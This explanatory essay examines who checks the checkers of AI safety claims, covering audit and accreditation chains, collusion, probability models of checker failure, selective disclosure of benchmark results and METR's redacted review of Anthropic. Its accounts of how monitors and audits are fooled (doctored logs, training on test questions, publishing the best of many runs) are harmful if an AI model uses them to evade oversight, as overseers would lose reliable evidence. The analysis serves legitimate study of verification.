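# The Regress Problem in Verification: Who Checks the Checker of an AI System

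## What is the regress problem in verification?

Verifying a claim means finding out whether it is true without simply taking the word of the party that makes it. The checker may be an inspector, a laboratory, a camera or a computer program. The result is only as reliable as the checker is honest and competent, so the checker should be checked too. But the same doubt applies to whoever or whatever does the second check. This is the regress problem in verification. It arises wherever people rely on inspection, including in company accounts and arms control. It has become a practical matter for artificial intelligence because AI companies make claims about the safety of their systems that outsiders can seldom test.

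### The example of the safety test

Suppose a company announces that its new AI model passed its safety tests. Its staff asked the model a thousand times, in varied wordings, for help making a dangerous virus, and the model refused every time. A hospital group considering buying the model cannot see the tests, and it knows the company earns more if the model passes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement as companies "checking their own homework" and points to its patchy record in other industries.

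The usual remedy is for the company to hire an outside auditor, which goes over the tests and confirms the result. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among the forum's member AI developers, lists confirming safety evaluations among the uses of outside assessors. The hospital group then relies on the auditor, but knows very little about it except that the company pays its fee. It may help to have an accreditor, an organisation that assesses auditors against a published standard and vouches for those that meet it, but then somebody has to vouch for the accreditor.

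| Party | What it states | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Company | The model passed the tests | The tests were sound, and the staff ran and reported them honestly |
| Auditor | The company's account of the tests is right | The model and records that the company handed over are the real ones |
| Accreditor | The auditor is competent and independent | The files it sampled are typical of the auditor's work |
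| Assessor of the accreditor | The accreditor applies its standard properly | Its own staff are competent and gain nothing from a pass |

Each layer of checking addresses a doubt about the layer below it but adds its own assumption. The layers also assess different things. The company and the auditor make statements about the model's tests, while the accreditor makes a statement about the auditor's work in general, quite possibly without having looked at this audit. Whoever assesses the accreditor is even further removed. Everyone above the auditor could therefore do faultless work while the model gives out instructions for making viruses.

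Such chains of checkers exist. In January 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced that it had obtained a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work (Anthropic, 2025). The certificate came from Schellman Compliance, a certification company accredited by an American body, the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB). ANAB's *International Recognition* page cites peer assessments by other accreditation bodies as evidence of ANAB's own reliability.

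That makes four layers. The certificate at the bottom covers Anthropic's policies, roles and procedures, including its testing procedures, but not the result of any one test. There is also a gap higher up, because ANAB's international recognition covers the certification of management systems in general, but the specific standards ANAB lists under that heading include quality and information security and not ISO/IEC 42001.

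Checkers can also be added side by side. BSI (2026), which certifies companies under the same AI standard, announced that it held accreditation from three bodies, in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands. With three accreditors, one careless accreditor is less likely to let a bad certifier through, but this does not settle who assesses the accreditors. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, asked "Should we audit the audit of the audits?" in 2024, when a US Senate bill proposed compulsory outside audits of some AI systems.

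### Who checks whom, and on what basis

In the example, the company is the *prover*, the party whose conduct or claim is under examination. The hospital group is the *verifier*, the party that wants to know whether the claim is true. The auditor is a *monitor*, which is a person, organisation or device that observes the prover and reports to the verifier. A party can change roles from one check to the next. When the accreditor checks the auditor's competence, the accreditor is the monitor and the auditor becomes a prover. The regress is the repetition of this change, with each monitor becoming the prover in the next check.

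The *trusted base* of a check is everything that must work or be honest for the check to mean anything, but that the check itself does not test. For the audit, this means that the model the auditor examined must be the one the hospitals will receive, the program that counted refusals must count correctly, nobody can have trained the model on the test questions, and the auditor's employees must write down what they saw. An accreditor can remove an item or two from the trusted base, for example by examining how the auditor trains its employees, but the accreditor's own diligence then becomes part of it.

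*Collusion* is a secret agreement between the monitor and the monitored to report falsely. For example, if the model gave usable help in 40 of the thousand trials, an auditor hoping for next year's contract would be colluding with the company if they secretly agreed to write "none". An auditor who copies the company's figure out of laziness also misinforms the hospitals, but there is no agreement, and measures against bribery would not catch it.

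In this field, calling something "trusted" means only that someone depends on it. The hospital group trusts the auditor once it acts on the report, even if it feels uneasy doing so. Something is *trustworthy* if it deserves that reliance. Schneider (2007), in a draft textbook on computer security, requires a trustworthy system to do everything its users expect and nothing they do not expect, and requires that there be "some compelling basis to believe that to be so". This last requirement leads to the regress, because the basis will often be a test or a review, which is another check. Under Schneider's definition, even a perfectly honest auditor is not trustworthy if it can give the hospitals no grounds for believing it is honest.

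A component can be trusted, trustworthy, both or neither. A scoring program with an undiscovered fault is trusted but not trustworthy, which is the dangerous combination. A scrupulous auditor whose reports nobody reads is trustworthy but not trusted, and the work is wasted. When engineers or auditors list the trusted base of a system, they identify where a failure would go unnoticed, but not how likely a failure is.

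### Guards and guardians

The problem has a famous Latin formulation, *quis custodiet ipsos custodes?*, "who will guard the guards themselves?" It comes from Juvenal's *Satire 6*, an abusive poem against Roman wives from around the early second century, in which friends advise a husband to lock his wife indoors. The speaker replies with the question and adds that the wife will plan accordingly and begin with the guards. A manuscript that an Oxford student found in 1899 contains a fuller version, in which the guards "get paid in kind for holding their tongues". Scholars still argue over which of these lines Juvenal wrote. The fuller version is more useful here because it shows how the guarding fails. The guards are at their posts and know what is going on, but they keep quiet because they take part in it.

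Some five centuries before Juvenal, a character in Plato's *Republic* expressed the opposite opinion. When Socrates describes the guardians, the class that is to protect and rule his ideal city, his companion Glaucon remarks that it would be absurd "that a guardian should need a guard". Modern writers like to contrast Juvenal's cynical line with Plato's optimistic one. Hurwicz (2007) does so at the start of his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, before asking whether self-interest could keep guards honest.

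Glaucon's remark is narrower than that in context. Socrates has just said that a guardian is the last person who should get drunk "and not know where on earth he is", and Glaucon agrees that a guard in such a state would need a guard of his own. A few pages later, Socrates also wants the guardians' character tested. The city should watch candidates from childhood, expose them to hardship, fear and pleasure, and reject those who give way, testing them "much more carefully than men do gold in the fire". It does this checking before appointing them and afterwards relies on the character the tests revealed. This puts the guardians in the city's trusted base, with their upbringing as the reason to trust them. It is a serious answer, though the tests themselves need judges. Socrates does call for a permanent overseer of the city's education, but this raises Juvenal's question again, since the overseer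 may also need overseeing.

### Endless, circular or grounded

Each checker in a chain of checkers is checked by someone new, by someone already in the chain, or by no one. If there is always someone new, the chain never ends. If someone already in the chain does the checking, the chain forms a circle. If no one does, the chain stops at a party that the verifier accepts without a further check. These are the only possibilities, although a real system can combine them in different places.

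Philosophers know the same choice from the theory of knowledge, where it concerns reasons for beliefs. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017), in *The Regress Problem*, illustrate it with someone who has heard from a neighbour that a poisonous snake has escaped from the zoo. How does the neighbour know? The police sent a message. The police had it from the director of the zoo, and the director from the curator of the reptile house. Each reason seems good only if a further reason stands behind it. Sextus Empiricus, a physician and philosopher of antiquity, recorded the three ways in which such a series can go, and the set now bears the name of an earlier and obscure sceptic, Agrippa. The sceptics thought that all three were failures:

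- An endless series never arrives at a point from which justification could start.
- A circle uses the belief in question to support itself.
- A stop is arbitrary. Anyone who can say why the series should stop just there has supplied another reason, and so has not stopped.

The sceptics concluded that one should suspend judgement, but others have defended each of the three options. Infinitists hold that an endless series of reasons can be harmless. Coherentists reply to the charge of circularity that support belongs to a whole web of beliefs, and that a simple loop is only a degenerate case of such a web. Aristotle held that the series stops, because "the starting-point of demonstration is not demonstration", and the foundationalists, long the dominant school, followed him. *The Structure of Justification* distinguishes two ways of stopping. A series of reasons may end in a belief that has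 no justification, or in a *basic* belief, which is justified, but not by inference from other beliefs. A chain of audits may likewise stop at the accreditor because nobody had the money to go further, or at something the verifier has its own grounds to rely on, such as a measurement that the hospital group's engineers made themselves.

All three options have counterparts among institutions. Nobody runs an endless series of audits, but Zweifel-Keegan suggests that policymakers could borrow from infinitism the idea that a long chain does no harm so long as each step adds some justification. Accreditation bodies form a circle. SECO's *The accreditation network*, a guide from the Swiss economics ministry, explains that national accreditation bodies belong to regional groups in which they assess one another. The regional groups undergo peer evaluation within a worldwide body, Global Accreditation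 Cooperation, which was formed in 2026 by the merger of two older organisations. The chain above Anthropic's certificate leads to this network. A coherentist would see some merit in it, since many bodies examine each other and any of them might expose a bad one. But every member benefits when the others' certificates are accepted everywhere, which may make members less willing to find fault. The European Union officially recognises the European group, so part of the network also rests on a political authority, which serves as a stopping point.

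The parallel with the theory of knowledge is imperfect in two ways. Unlike reasons for a belief, the links in a chain of verification are mostly people and organisations, who cost money and can take bribes, get bored, or notice that a favourable answer would bring in more business. The hospital group also needs only enough confidence to decide whether to buy, rather than the certainty the sceptics demanded. How much of the sceptical argument still applies at that lower standard is a separate question.

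### Looking and telling

If the chain stops at the auditor, and the hospital group accepts the report without asking who vouches for it, the group is trusting both that the auditor really looked and that it is telling the truth about what it saw. Plato's drunken guardian fails to look, while Juvenal's guards fail to tell the truth.

Either failure can put the same sentence, "the model passed," in the audit report that the hospitals read. In one case the company gives the auditor only a file of results, and the auditor truthfully certifies that the file shows a thousand refusals, despite having seen almost nothing else. Brundage and colleagues say that in less demanding kinds of audit, auditors rely more on what the company chooses to supply. In the other case the auditor sits beside the engineers for a week, counts 40 failures and reports none.

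Observers and reporters need different qualities to be reliable. An observer needs access, skill, time and attention. A reporter needs to have nothing to gain from lying, or a lot to lose, or a way of reporting that makes lying impossible. A party can meet one set of requirements without meeting the other. A program that records every question and answer during the tests does so without lapses in attention, which makes it a better observer than most people. But if the recording is stored on the company's own computers, the company can edit it before anyone else sees it, and the hospitals still have no reporter they can rely on. An inspector known for her integrity could report reliably, but she can't observe the tests if the company won't let her into the room.

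## Does the argument prove that a trusted base is needed?

The regress argument does much better against certainty than against confidence. In steps, it runs as follows:

1. The result of a check is evidence only if the checker is reliable.
2. The verifier must establish that the checker is reliable before relying on the result.
3. Establishing a checker's reliability takes another check.
4. A series of checks that never ends, or that returns to its starting point, establishes nothing.

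Together these premises imply that no check ever establishes anything. Few people accept this conclusion, so the usual response is to exempt one checker from the second premise and rely on it without checking it. That checker becomes part of the trusted base, and in this sense the argument seems to prove that verification needs such a base.

Each premise has its opponents. Anyone who thinks in probabilities will object to the first, because a mediocre auditor's report is still some evidence as long as a safe model is more likely to pass than an unsafe one. In the theory of knowledge, reliabilists reject the second because they think a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if nobody has established that the process is reliable. This does little to help a hospital group that has to pick a reliable auditor out of several. Foundationalists reject the third because they think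 people can establish some things without a further check, for instance by direct observation. An economist may also reject it, arguing that an auditor with a lot to lose from lying needs no overseer. Infinitists and coherentists reject the fourth.

The conclusion can mean that without an unchecked base, a verifier cannot be *certain* of the prover's claim (the strong reading), or that it cannot even have *justified confidence* in it (the weak reading). The names refer to the standard of proof. The weak reading is the bolder claim, because it makes an unchecked base a condition of knowing anything about the prover. The dispute is about the weak reading, since the strong one is correct but matters little in practice. Certainty would require infallible checkers, and relying on a checker without checking it does not make it infallible.

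### Vicious and harmless regresses

Philosophers call a regress vicious if it is a reason to reject the view that leads to it. Many regresses are harmless. *Infinite Regress Arguments*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example that every natural number has a successor, which is another natural number. Hardly anyone minds that this series is endless. The claim that every event is caused by an earlier event leads to a series with the same structure, but what we know about events makes this one hard to believe, because there is evidence that time began a finite time ago.

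By that test, an endless series of new auditors fails because the world has a limited number of auditors, but this objection is shallow. A journal article also titled *Infinite Regress Arguments* distinguishes between using a regress to refute a universal claim and using one to show that a proposed solution never solves its problem. The shortage of auditors refutes the universal claim that every checker is checked by a new one, but it leaves open whether more checking would solve the problem if auditors were unlimited.

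In the encyclopedia entry's example, Anne borrows a bag of sugar from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi, and so on forever. Everyone can say where their sugar came from, but nobody ever had any of their own, so it is a mystery how there is any sugar at all. If reasons for trust are like the sugar, no checker in an endless chain has any to pass on.

Peter Klein, the best-known infinitist, denies that reasons are like this. In his view, one statement can be a reason for another simply because it makes the other probable enough. The first statement needs a further reason behind it, but does not get its force from that reason.

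Both pictures fit part of the auditing case. An auditor's honesty does not come from the accreditor or depend on anyone checking it. But the hospital group's grounds for *believing* that the auditor is honest may come from the accreditor, and those grounds are worthless if the accreditor is a sham. Checks can therefore work despite the regress, but the regress threatens anyone's ability to tell that they do.

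The philosopher Graham Priest describes an endless row of objects, each of which is active only if the next one activates it. Under this rule, the objects could all be active or all be passive, and nothing in the row determines which. Similarly, if each checker in a chain is sound exactly when its own checker is sound, they could all be sound or all be unsound, and only information from outside the chain could determine which.

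### Must something be certain?

The American philosopher C. I. Lewis defended a stronger claim than the weak reading. "If anything is to be probable, then something must be certain," he wrote in 1946. He argued that probabilities shrink when multiplied. If each of ten links in a chain holds with a probability of 90%, the product is about 35%, and it approaches zero as more links are added.

Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017), in *Fading Foundations*, show where this goes wrong. Multiplying leaves out the cases in which the supporting statement is false but the supported one is true anyway. The correct formula, the rule of total probability, has a second term for them:

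P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not-B) × P(not-B)

Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, pointed this out to Lewis in 1951. Lewis doubted that the extra term would help and challenged him to prove that an endless chain could yield anything but zero. Reichenbach died in 1953 and, as far as anyone knows, never replied. Atkinson and Peijnenburg answer for him with the example of a family of bacteria. A bacterium has a 99% chance of having a certain trait if its mother had it, and a 4% chance if its mother did not. With a hundred generations between a bacterium and its first ancestor, the probability is 80.1% if the ancestor certainly had the trait and 79.6% if it certainly lacked it. As the line lengthens, both figures approach 80%. Atkinson and Peijnenburg call this decline in the ancestor's influence "fading foundations".

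As a general claim, then, the weak reading is false if it means that confidence needs a starting point that is certain. But chains of auditors are short, so confidence in the final claim still depends almost entirely on the top of the chain. Suppose the bacterial figures applied to checkers, so that each layer is sound 99% of the time if the layer above it is sound and 4% of the time otherwise. In a chain of three links, an assessor checks the accreditor, the accreditor checks the auditor, and the auditor checks the company's claim. The claim then has a 97% chance of being right if the assessor is sound and an 11% chance if it is not.

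The top layer matters much less when each layer depends less on the one above it. If each layer is sound 90% of the time under a sound layer and 50% of the time under an unsound one, the bottom layer is sound 84% of the time when the top is sound and 78% when it is not. But then the upper layers make little difference to the lower ones, so there is little reason to have them.

Atkinson and Peijnenburg add two qualifications. First, if the links approach certainty fast enough along the chain, the influence of the starting point never fades. Second, the 99% and the 4% are themselves inputs. In the bacteria example, they come from laboratory counts, and Atkinson and Peijnenburg do not object if a foundationalist calls these percentages the new foundation. For a chain of checkers, someone would have to count how often auditors do good work under good and bad accreditors, and the verifier would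 have to rely on that count.

### Adding more checkers

Yampolskiy's *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) applies the regress to mathematical proofs, software and AI. He cites an estimate that at least a third of mathematical publications contain errors, which is why mathematicians want several people to examine an important proof. Each additional independent verifier raises confidence in the result, but because of the regress, confidence can only approach 100%, never reach it. The chain typically ends with one human, whose inner workings nobody can verify with current technology. One type of verifier in his classification amounts to a trusted base, because people accept its correctness without justification, as they accept an axiom.

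Yampolskiy concludes that AI is "unverifiable and so potentially unsafe", but his argument supports only the strong reading. He also says that methods such as probabilistic verification should give as much assurance as people are willing to pay for, and he describes his argument as "certainly not guaranteed to be correct, but probably is". A hospital group could reasonably buy a model with that level of assurance.

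The promise that confidence will keep rising with each added layer of checkers depends on the layers being independent, meaning that a failure in one doesn't make a failure in another more likely. Suppose a company has broken a safety rule, and three layers of checkers look for the violation. Each layer misses it 20% of the time. If the layers are independent, all three miss it 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time.

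Suppose there is also a 5% chance of a common-cause failure, in which a single fault or interest makes every layer fail together. For example, all three might rely on the same log files, which the company has doctored. In the other 95% of cases, the layers fail independently as before. The chance that all three miss the violation is now 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008 = 0.0576, or about 5.8%.

| Number of layers | All miss, if independent | All miss, with a 5% common cause |
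|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 24% |
| 2 | 4% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 5.03% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | just over 5% |

Adding layers can't bring the total below 5%, but with three layers in place, halving the chance of a common-cause failure would bring it down to 3.3%. The money for a fourth auditor would usually be better spent on giving the third one its own access to the evidence.

The 0.8% figure assumes that the three layers fail independently. None of the layers tests this assumption, so it becomes part of the trusted base for anyone who uses the figure. Someone could partly test it by planting a hundred known violations and counting how many get past all three layers, though that person would then be another checker. About one would get through if the layers fail independently, and about six if they share the common cause. The trial would be good at finding shared blind spots,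 a particular worry if the checkers are AI models with correlated errors. It would be worse at finding shared interests, since nobody has much reason to cover up a violation planted as a test.

### What one audit is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much a verifier can learn from an auditor it does not fully trust. Suppose 100 of 1,000 companies have committed a violation. An honest auditor catches 80% of violations and never raises a false alarm. One auditor in five is *captured*, meaning that it serves the company's interests. A captured auditor passes every company.

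All 900 compliant companies pass. Of the 100 violators, 20 have captured auditors and pass. The other 80 have honest auditors, who miss 16 of them. In total 936 companies pass, and 36 of those are violators. As a formula:

P(violation given a pass) = (0.1 × 0.36) / (0.1 × 0.36 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.038

A pass lowers the chance of a violation from 10% to about 3.8%. If the auditor were certain to be honest, 20 violators would pass along with the 900 compliant companies, so the chance would be 2.2%. Doubt about the auditor makes the pass less informative but still useful. Even if half of all auditors were captured, a pass would lower the chance to about 6.3%. So the second premise is too strict. The verifier needs only an estimate of how likely the auditor is to be honest, not proof.

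Whether 3.8% is low enough depends on the decision. A hospital group that accepts any risk below 5% can buy the model, while one that insists on less than 3% must learn more about the auditor or the model. This weakens the sceptics' complaint that every stopping place is arbitrary. Atkinson and Peijnenburg describe justification as a trade-off between accuracy and the number of reasons a person considers. On that view, it is sensible to stop when the next reason would make too little difference to matter.

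The 20% capture rate must itself be estimated, but uncertainty about it does not by itself restart the regress. If the hospital group thinks the rate is equally likely to be 0% or 40%, the chance of a violation after a pass is still 3.8%, because only the average enters the calculation. A biased estimate does more harm. Companies with something to hide have more reason to capture their auditors, and if violators manage it 40% of the time, the chance of a violation after a pass is about 5.5%. A hospital group with a limit of 5%, still using the 20% estimate, would then buy a model it should have turned down.

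Repeating the audit has limited value because, although an honest auditor who starts afresh each time will eventually find the violation, a captured one never will. However many passes the same auditor issues, the chance of a violation never falls below 2.2%, which is the chance that remains after a single pass from an auditor certain to be honest.

### Checkers that check one another

The circle of accreditation bodies raises an old question about coherentism, which is whether mutual support adds evidence or only shows agreement. Lewis compared mutually supporting beliefs to witnesses in court, whose agreeing testimonies can lead to a verdict even if none of them would be enough alone. *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia, sets out the two standard objections. A system can be perfectly coherent and have no contact with reality, and any coherent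 system may have an equally coherent rival that contradicts it. For example, two accreditation networks could each approve all their own members and reject the other's.

In formal work on witnesses, agreement raises the probability of a claim only if each witness has some credibility individually, as Roche reports in *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*. A small amount can be enough. Suppose two laboratories independently repeat the thousand safety tests on the AI model, and both report 40 failures. Each laboratory measures correctly only one time in ten and otherwise reports a random number between 0 and 1,000. The two reports are still more than 12,000 times as likely if the true number is 40 as if it is some other number, because laboratories that err at random seldom arrive at the same wrong answer.

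Small changes to the example weaken or remove this effect. If the laboratories always choose at random, their agreement is equally likely whatever the truth is, so it provides no evidence. If the second laboratory copies the first, its report adds nothing. Agreement is also much weaker evidence if the reports say only "pass" or "fail". Two laboratories that are right one time in ten and otherwise toss a coin will often agree by accident, and two passes raise the odds that the model is safe by a factor of only about 1.5. A verifier that wants to learn from agreement should ask for detailed results and make sure that the checkers cannot see each other's results.

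Mutual approval among accreditation bodies also adds evidence only if a bad member is less likely than a good one to get a favourable report. If the members approve each other as a courtesy, all of them will be approved whether they are good or bad.

Atkinson and Peijnenburg show that a circle can at least make mathematical sense. With the bacterial figures of 99% and 4%, each member of a circle has an 80% chance of being sound, the same as in an endless chain. This result depends heavily on the 4% figure. If a body with an unsound assessor were sound only 0.1% of the time, each member's chance would fall from 80% to 9%. If each member were sound exactly when its assessor was, any probability would fit, as with Priest's row of objects.

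*Trusting the Verifier*, a teaching slide from TPTP, a project that maintains test problems for theorem-proving software, describes that last case. It says of cross verification, in which each program checks the others' proofs, that "either they're all wrong or all right". This slightly oversimplifies, since two programs can have different faults that the proofs they exchange happen not to expose. But the slide's remedy, testing against experience, is the right kind because it brings in information from outside the circle of programs.

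### A system that vouches for itself

The smallest circle has one member. Yampolskiy notes that people often propose a verifier that verifies itself as a way to avoid the regress, and that an error in such a verifier could cause it to certify itself wrongly. He also mentions a limit that comes from Gödel's work in logic. The relevant result is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which applies to a formal system of axioms and rules under three conditions:

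- The system is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation.
- A computer could list its axioms and check its proofs mechanically.
- It contains enough arithmetic to represent its own proofs and reason about them. The usual axioms for the natural numbers, known as Peano arithmetic, are more than enough.

Such a system cannot prove the standard arithmetical statement of its own consistency. It also cannot prove that it is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. A sound system never proves that 0 = 1, so a proof of soundness would give the proof of consistency that the theorem rules out.

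By the ordinary rules of logic, a contradiction implies every statement, so an inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own consistency. Among systems that meet the second and third conditions, only the inconsistent ones can do this, so a proof by such a system that it is consistent would show that it is inconsistent.

The theorem is about formal systems, so it has no bearing on whether an auditor is honest. It also does not prevent anyone from verifying a particular program, and faults in proof-checking software such as Lean are a separate problem. Some weaker systems, which fail the third condition, do prove their own consistency, but that would not reassure anyone who already doubted their proofs.

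A different system can also supply the missing proof. Set theory proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Someone who doubts set theory then needs another system to prove that set theory is consistent, and by Gödel's theorem it cannot be one that set theory already contains. Most mathematicians do not seek such a proof. They rely on set theory partly because a century of heavy use has not turned up a contradiction, although this does not prove that none exists.

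## Why can the monitor not simply look for itself?

An outside monitor usually sees only what the prover shows it, and the prover knows a great deal more. Because the hospital group's auditor cannot see everything the company does, it has to rely on the company's account of its safety tests, so it matters whether that account is true. Economists call this difference in knowledge *information asymmetry* and distinguish two forms of it.

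*Hidden action* is conduct that the verifier cannot observe, such as the company training its model on the questions in the safety test. *Hidden knowledge* is a fact that the prover knows and the verifier does not, such as the model's failure on an earlier version of the test. The two call for different remedies. A monitor posted in the company's offices from today might catch the training on test questions, but would not learn about the earlier failure unless someone disclosed it.

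An AI company knows many things that outsiders do not:

- It knows what is in its training data. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, cite research that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark questions in the training of about half of 31 models. A developer can search its own files for such leaks, while outsiders have to infer them.
- It knows what its unreleased models can do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that its rate of progress had not changed, apart from a single jump. The scores of its internal models rule that out.
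- It knows which tests it ran and then discarded.
- It knows how its staff use the models. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) relays Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code added to its production software. Outsiders learned this because Anthropic chose to tell them.
- It knows about incidents, though sometimes late. A blog post, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), picks out an eleven-month gap in the classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. Anthropic disclosed the gap but had not noticed it earlier.

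In the case of the classifiers, an inspector who questioned the staff halfway through those eleven months could have received an honest but wrong answer. Access to a company's knowledge does not reveal problems the company has failed to notice.

### When silence gives the answer away

A prover will sometimes reveal what it knows voluntarily. In separate papers from 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom worked out when a seller will do this. Their argument assumes that the seller can withhold evidence but not fake it, that buyers know the evidence exists, and that disclosing it costs nothing.

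Suppose a laboratory has given eight companies certificates, which nobody can forge, stating how safe their models are. The scores are 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 80, one for each company. Buyers know this but do not know which company has which score, and they pay more for a model they expect to be safer. If all eight companies keep quiet, buyers assume the average, 45, so the four companies with 50 or more gain by publishing. That changes what buyers conclude about the rest:

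| Scores of the companies still silent | What buyers assume about them | Who gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 80 | 45 | 50 and above |
| 10 to 40 | 25 | 30 and 40 |
| 10 and 20 | 15 | 20 |
| 10 | 10 | Nobody |

Economists call this process unravelling. It can happen all at once, because buyers who follow the argument will assume the worst of any silent company from the start, and every company except the worst will then publish immediately. The verifier has to be suspicious of silence and have a laboratory it can rely on, but it doesn't need access to the companies' offices.

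In 1985 Ronald Dye, an accounting scholar, dropped the assumption that buyers know the evidence exists. Suppose there are eight more companies whose models are equally good on average but which never had them tested and cannot prove it. Silence now has an innocent explanation. The companies with scores of 10, 20 and 30 can hide among the eight untested ones, and buyers value all eleven at the average:

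(8 × 45 + 10 + 20 + 30) / 11 ≈ 38

The company with a score of 40 still gains by publishing, but the one with 30 does not. The maker of the worst model in the market gets the price of a model that scored 38. Even a few untested companies make it worthwhile for low scorers to stay silent. If only one company in ten were untested, those with scores of 10 and 20 would still keep quiet, and buyers would value a silent company at about 24.

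AI safety testing is closer to Dye's case. Outsiders have no list of the tests a company ran, so when a report omits a result, they can't tell whether the test went badly or was never run. Even if every statement in the report is true, the report may lack *completeness* because it leaves out something relevant. Arms inspectors have the same difficulty with sites that a state never declares. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, called the company's 186-page report of August 2026 a moderately positive update, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

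One remedy is to make public that the evidence exists, even when its content is not public. Medical researchers register clinical trials before they run them, so people notice when a trial's results are never published. A similar register of safety tests would move AI companies closer to the conditions that Grossman and Milgrom assumed, as long as the companies could not hide unregistered tests.

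### The best of 27

A company can also mislead by publishing a genuine result without disclosing how many attempts it took. Chatbot Arena is a website that publicly ranks models using votes from visitors, who compare answers from two anonymous models and choose the better one. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, the site let a small group of developers test several models privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta tested 27 private variants before it released its Llama 4 models.

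Suppose all 27 variants were equally good. Each measured score is the true value plus some random noise, so any single score is as likely to be too high as too low. The *highest* score is too low only if all 27 are, and the chance of that is 1 in 2²⁷, or about one in 134 million. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the chance that the highest of the 27 lies less than *x* standard deviations above the true value is

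P(highest < x) = Φ(x)²⁷

where Φ(x) is the same probability for a single score. The average of this distribution is 2.0. A developer that publishes its best result should therefore expect to overstate the model's quality by two standard deviations of noise, even though every measurement was honest. With ten variants the figure is 1.5, and with a hundred it is 2.5.

The same thing can happen in a safety test. Suppose a model gives usable help with a virus in 40 of a thousand trials on average, with a standard deviation of about 6 from one run of the test to the next. A company that ran the whole test 27 times would expect about 28 of these failures in its best run, and it could show an auditor the complete and unaltered record of that run.

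How much this matters on the Arena is disputed. In simulations by Singh and colleagues, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points, enough to raise a model's win rate in an even match from 50% to 64%. LMArena, the site's operator, replied that the simulation treated real differences as luck. It also said that private testing was open to all developers, and that it published scores only for models that developers went on to release.

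The operator has a point about the size of the effect. With 3,000 votes per variant against evenly matched opponents, the noise has a standard deviation of about 6 points, so luck alone would add about 13 points to the highest of 27 scores. A gain of 100 points from ten variants would have to come mostly from real differences between them, and a better variant's higher score is not false. But *The Leaderboard Illusion* also reports experiments on the live site in which submitting several variants could bring an advantage even when the models were identical or nearly so. A fresh round of votes on the chosen variant alone would remove the part of the gain due to luck, without anyone needing to know about the other 26.

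### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The Arena at least collects its own votes, but for some questions the company holds all the data. One such question is how much AI speeds up the development of better AI, which affects how long outsiders have to notice a new danger before the next model arrives. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, investigated this question at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026.

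Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate took about two and a half full-time staff and fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models for the work. Anthropic provided training metrics, figures on computing power, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one, but it could decline individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

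Most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main published evidence is a composite of many benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Alternative analyses gave results between 1.1 and 2.9. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

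Readers cannot see most of the reasons for these judgements. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with the statement that the company "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it made the redactions to withhold confidential details that could help its competitors speed up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The withheld material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

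METR also compared the risk report Anthropic published in August with the private version. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

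The public sentence fairly stated Anthropic's central estimate, but it did not show how close that estimate was to the company's early warning threshold or how unsure the company was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, and also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

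### What a reader can infer from a redacted finding

The unravelling argument does not justify treating every redaction here as bad news, because it assumes that disclosure does the company no harm. If the withheld details really would help competitors, Anthropic had reason to redact them whether they pointed to an acceleration of 1.3 or of 3. It is also unclear which figure would be bad news. A high figure may alarm regulators but please investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

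Readers can therefore learn little about the size of the acceleration from the redactions. They can learn more from METR's verdict, because METR has seen material that they have not, but the verdict's value depends on METR's competence and honesty. METR wrote that the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". It also disclosed facts that bear on its reliability: it could lose future access by criticising a company's redactions, and one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the team member's work.

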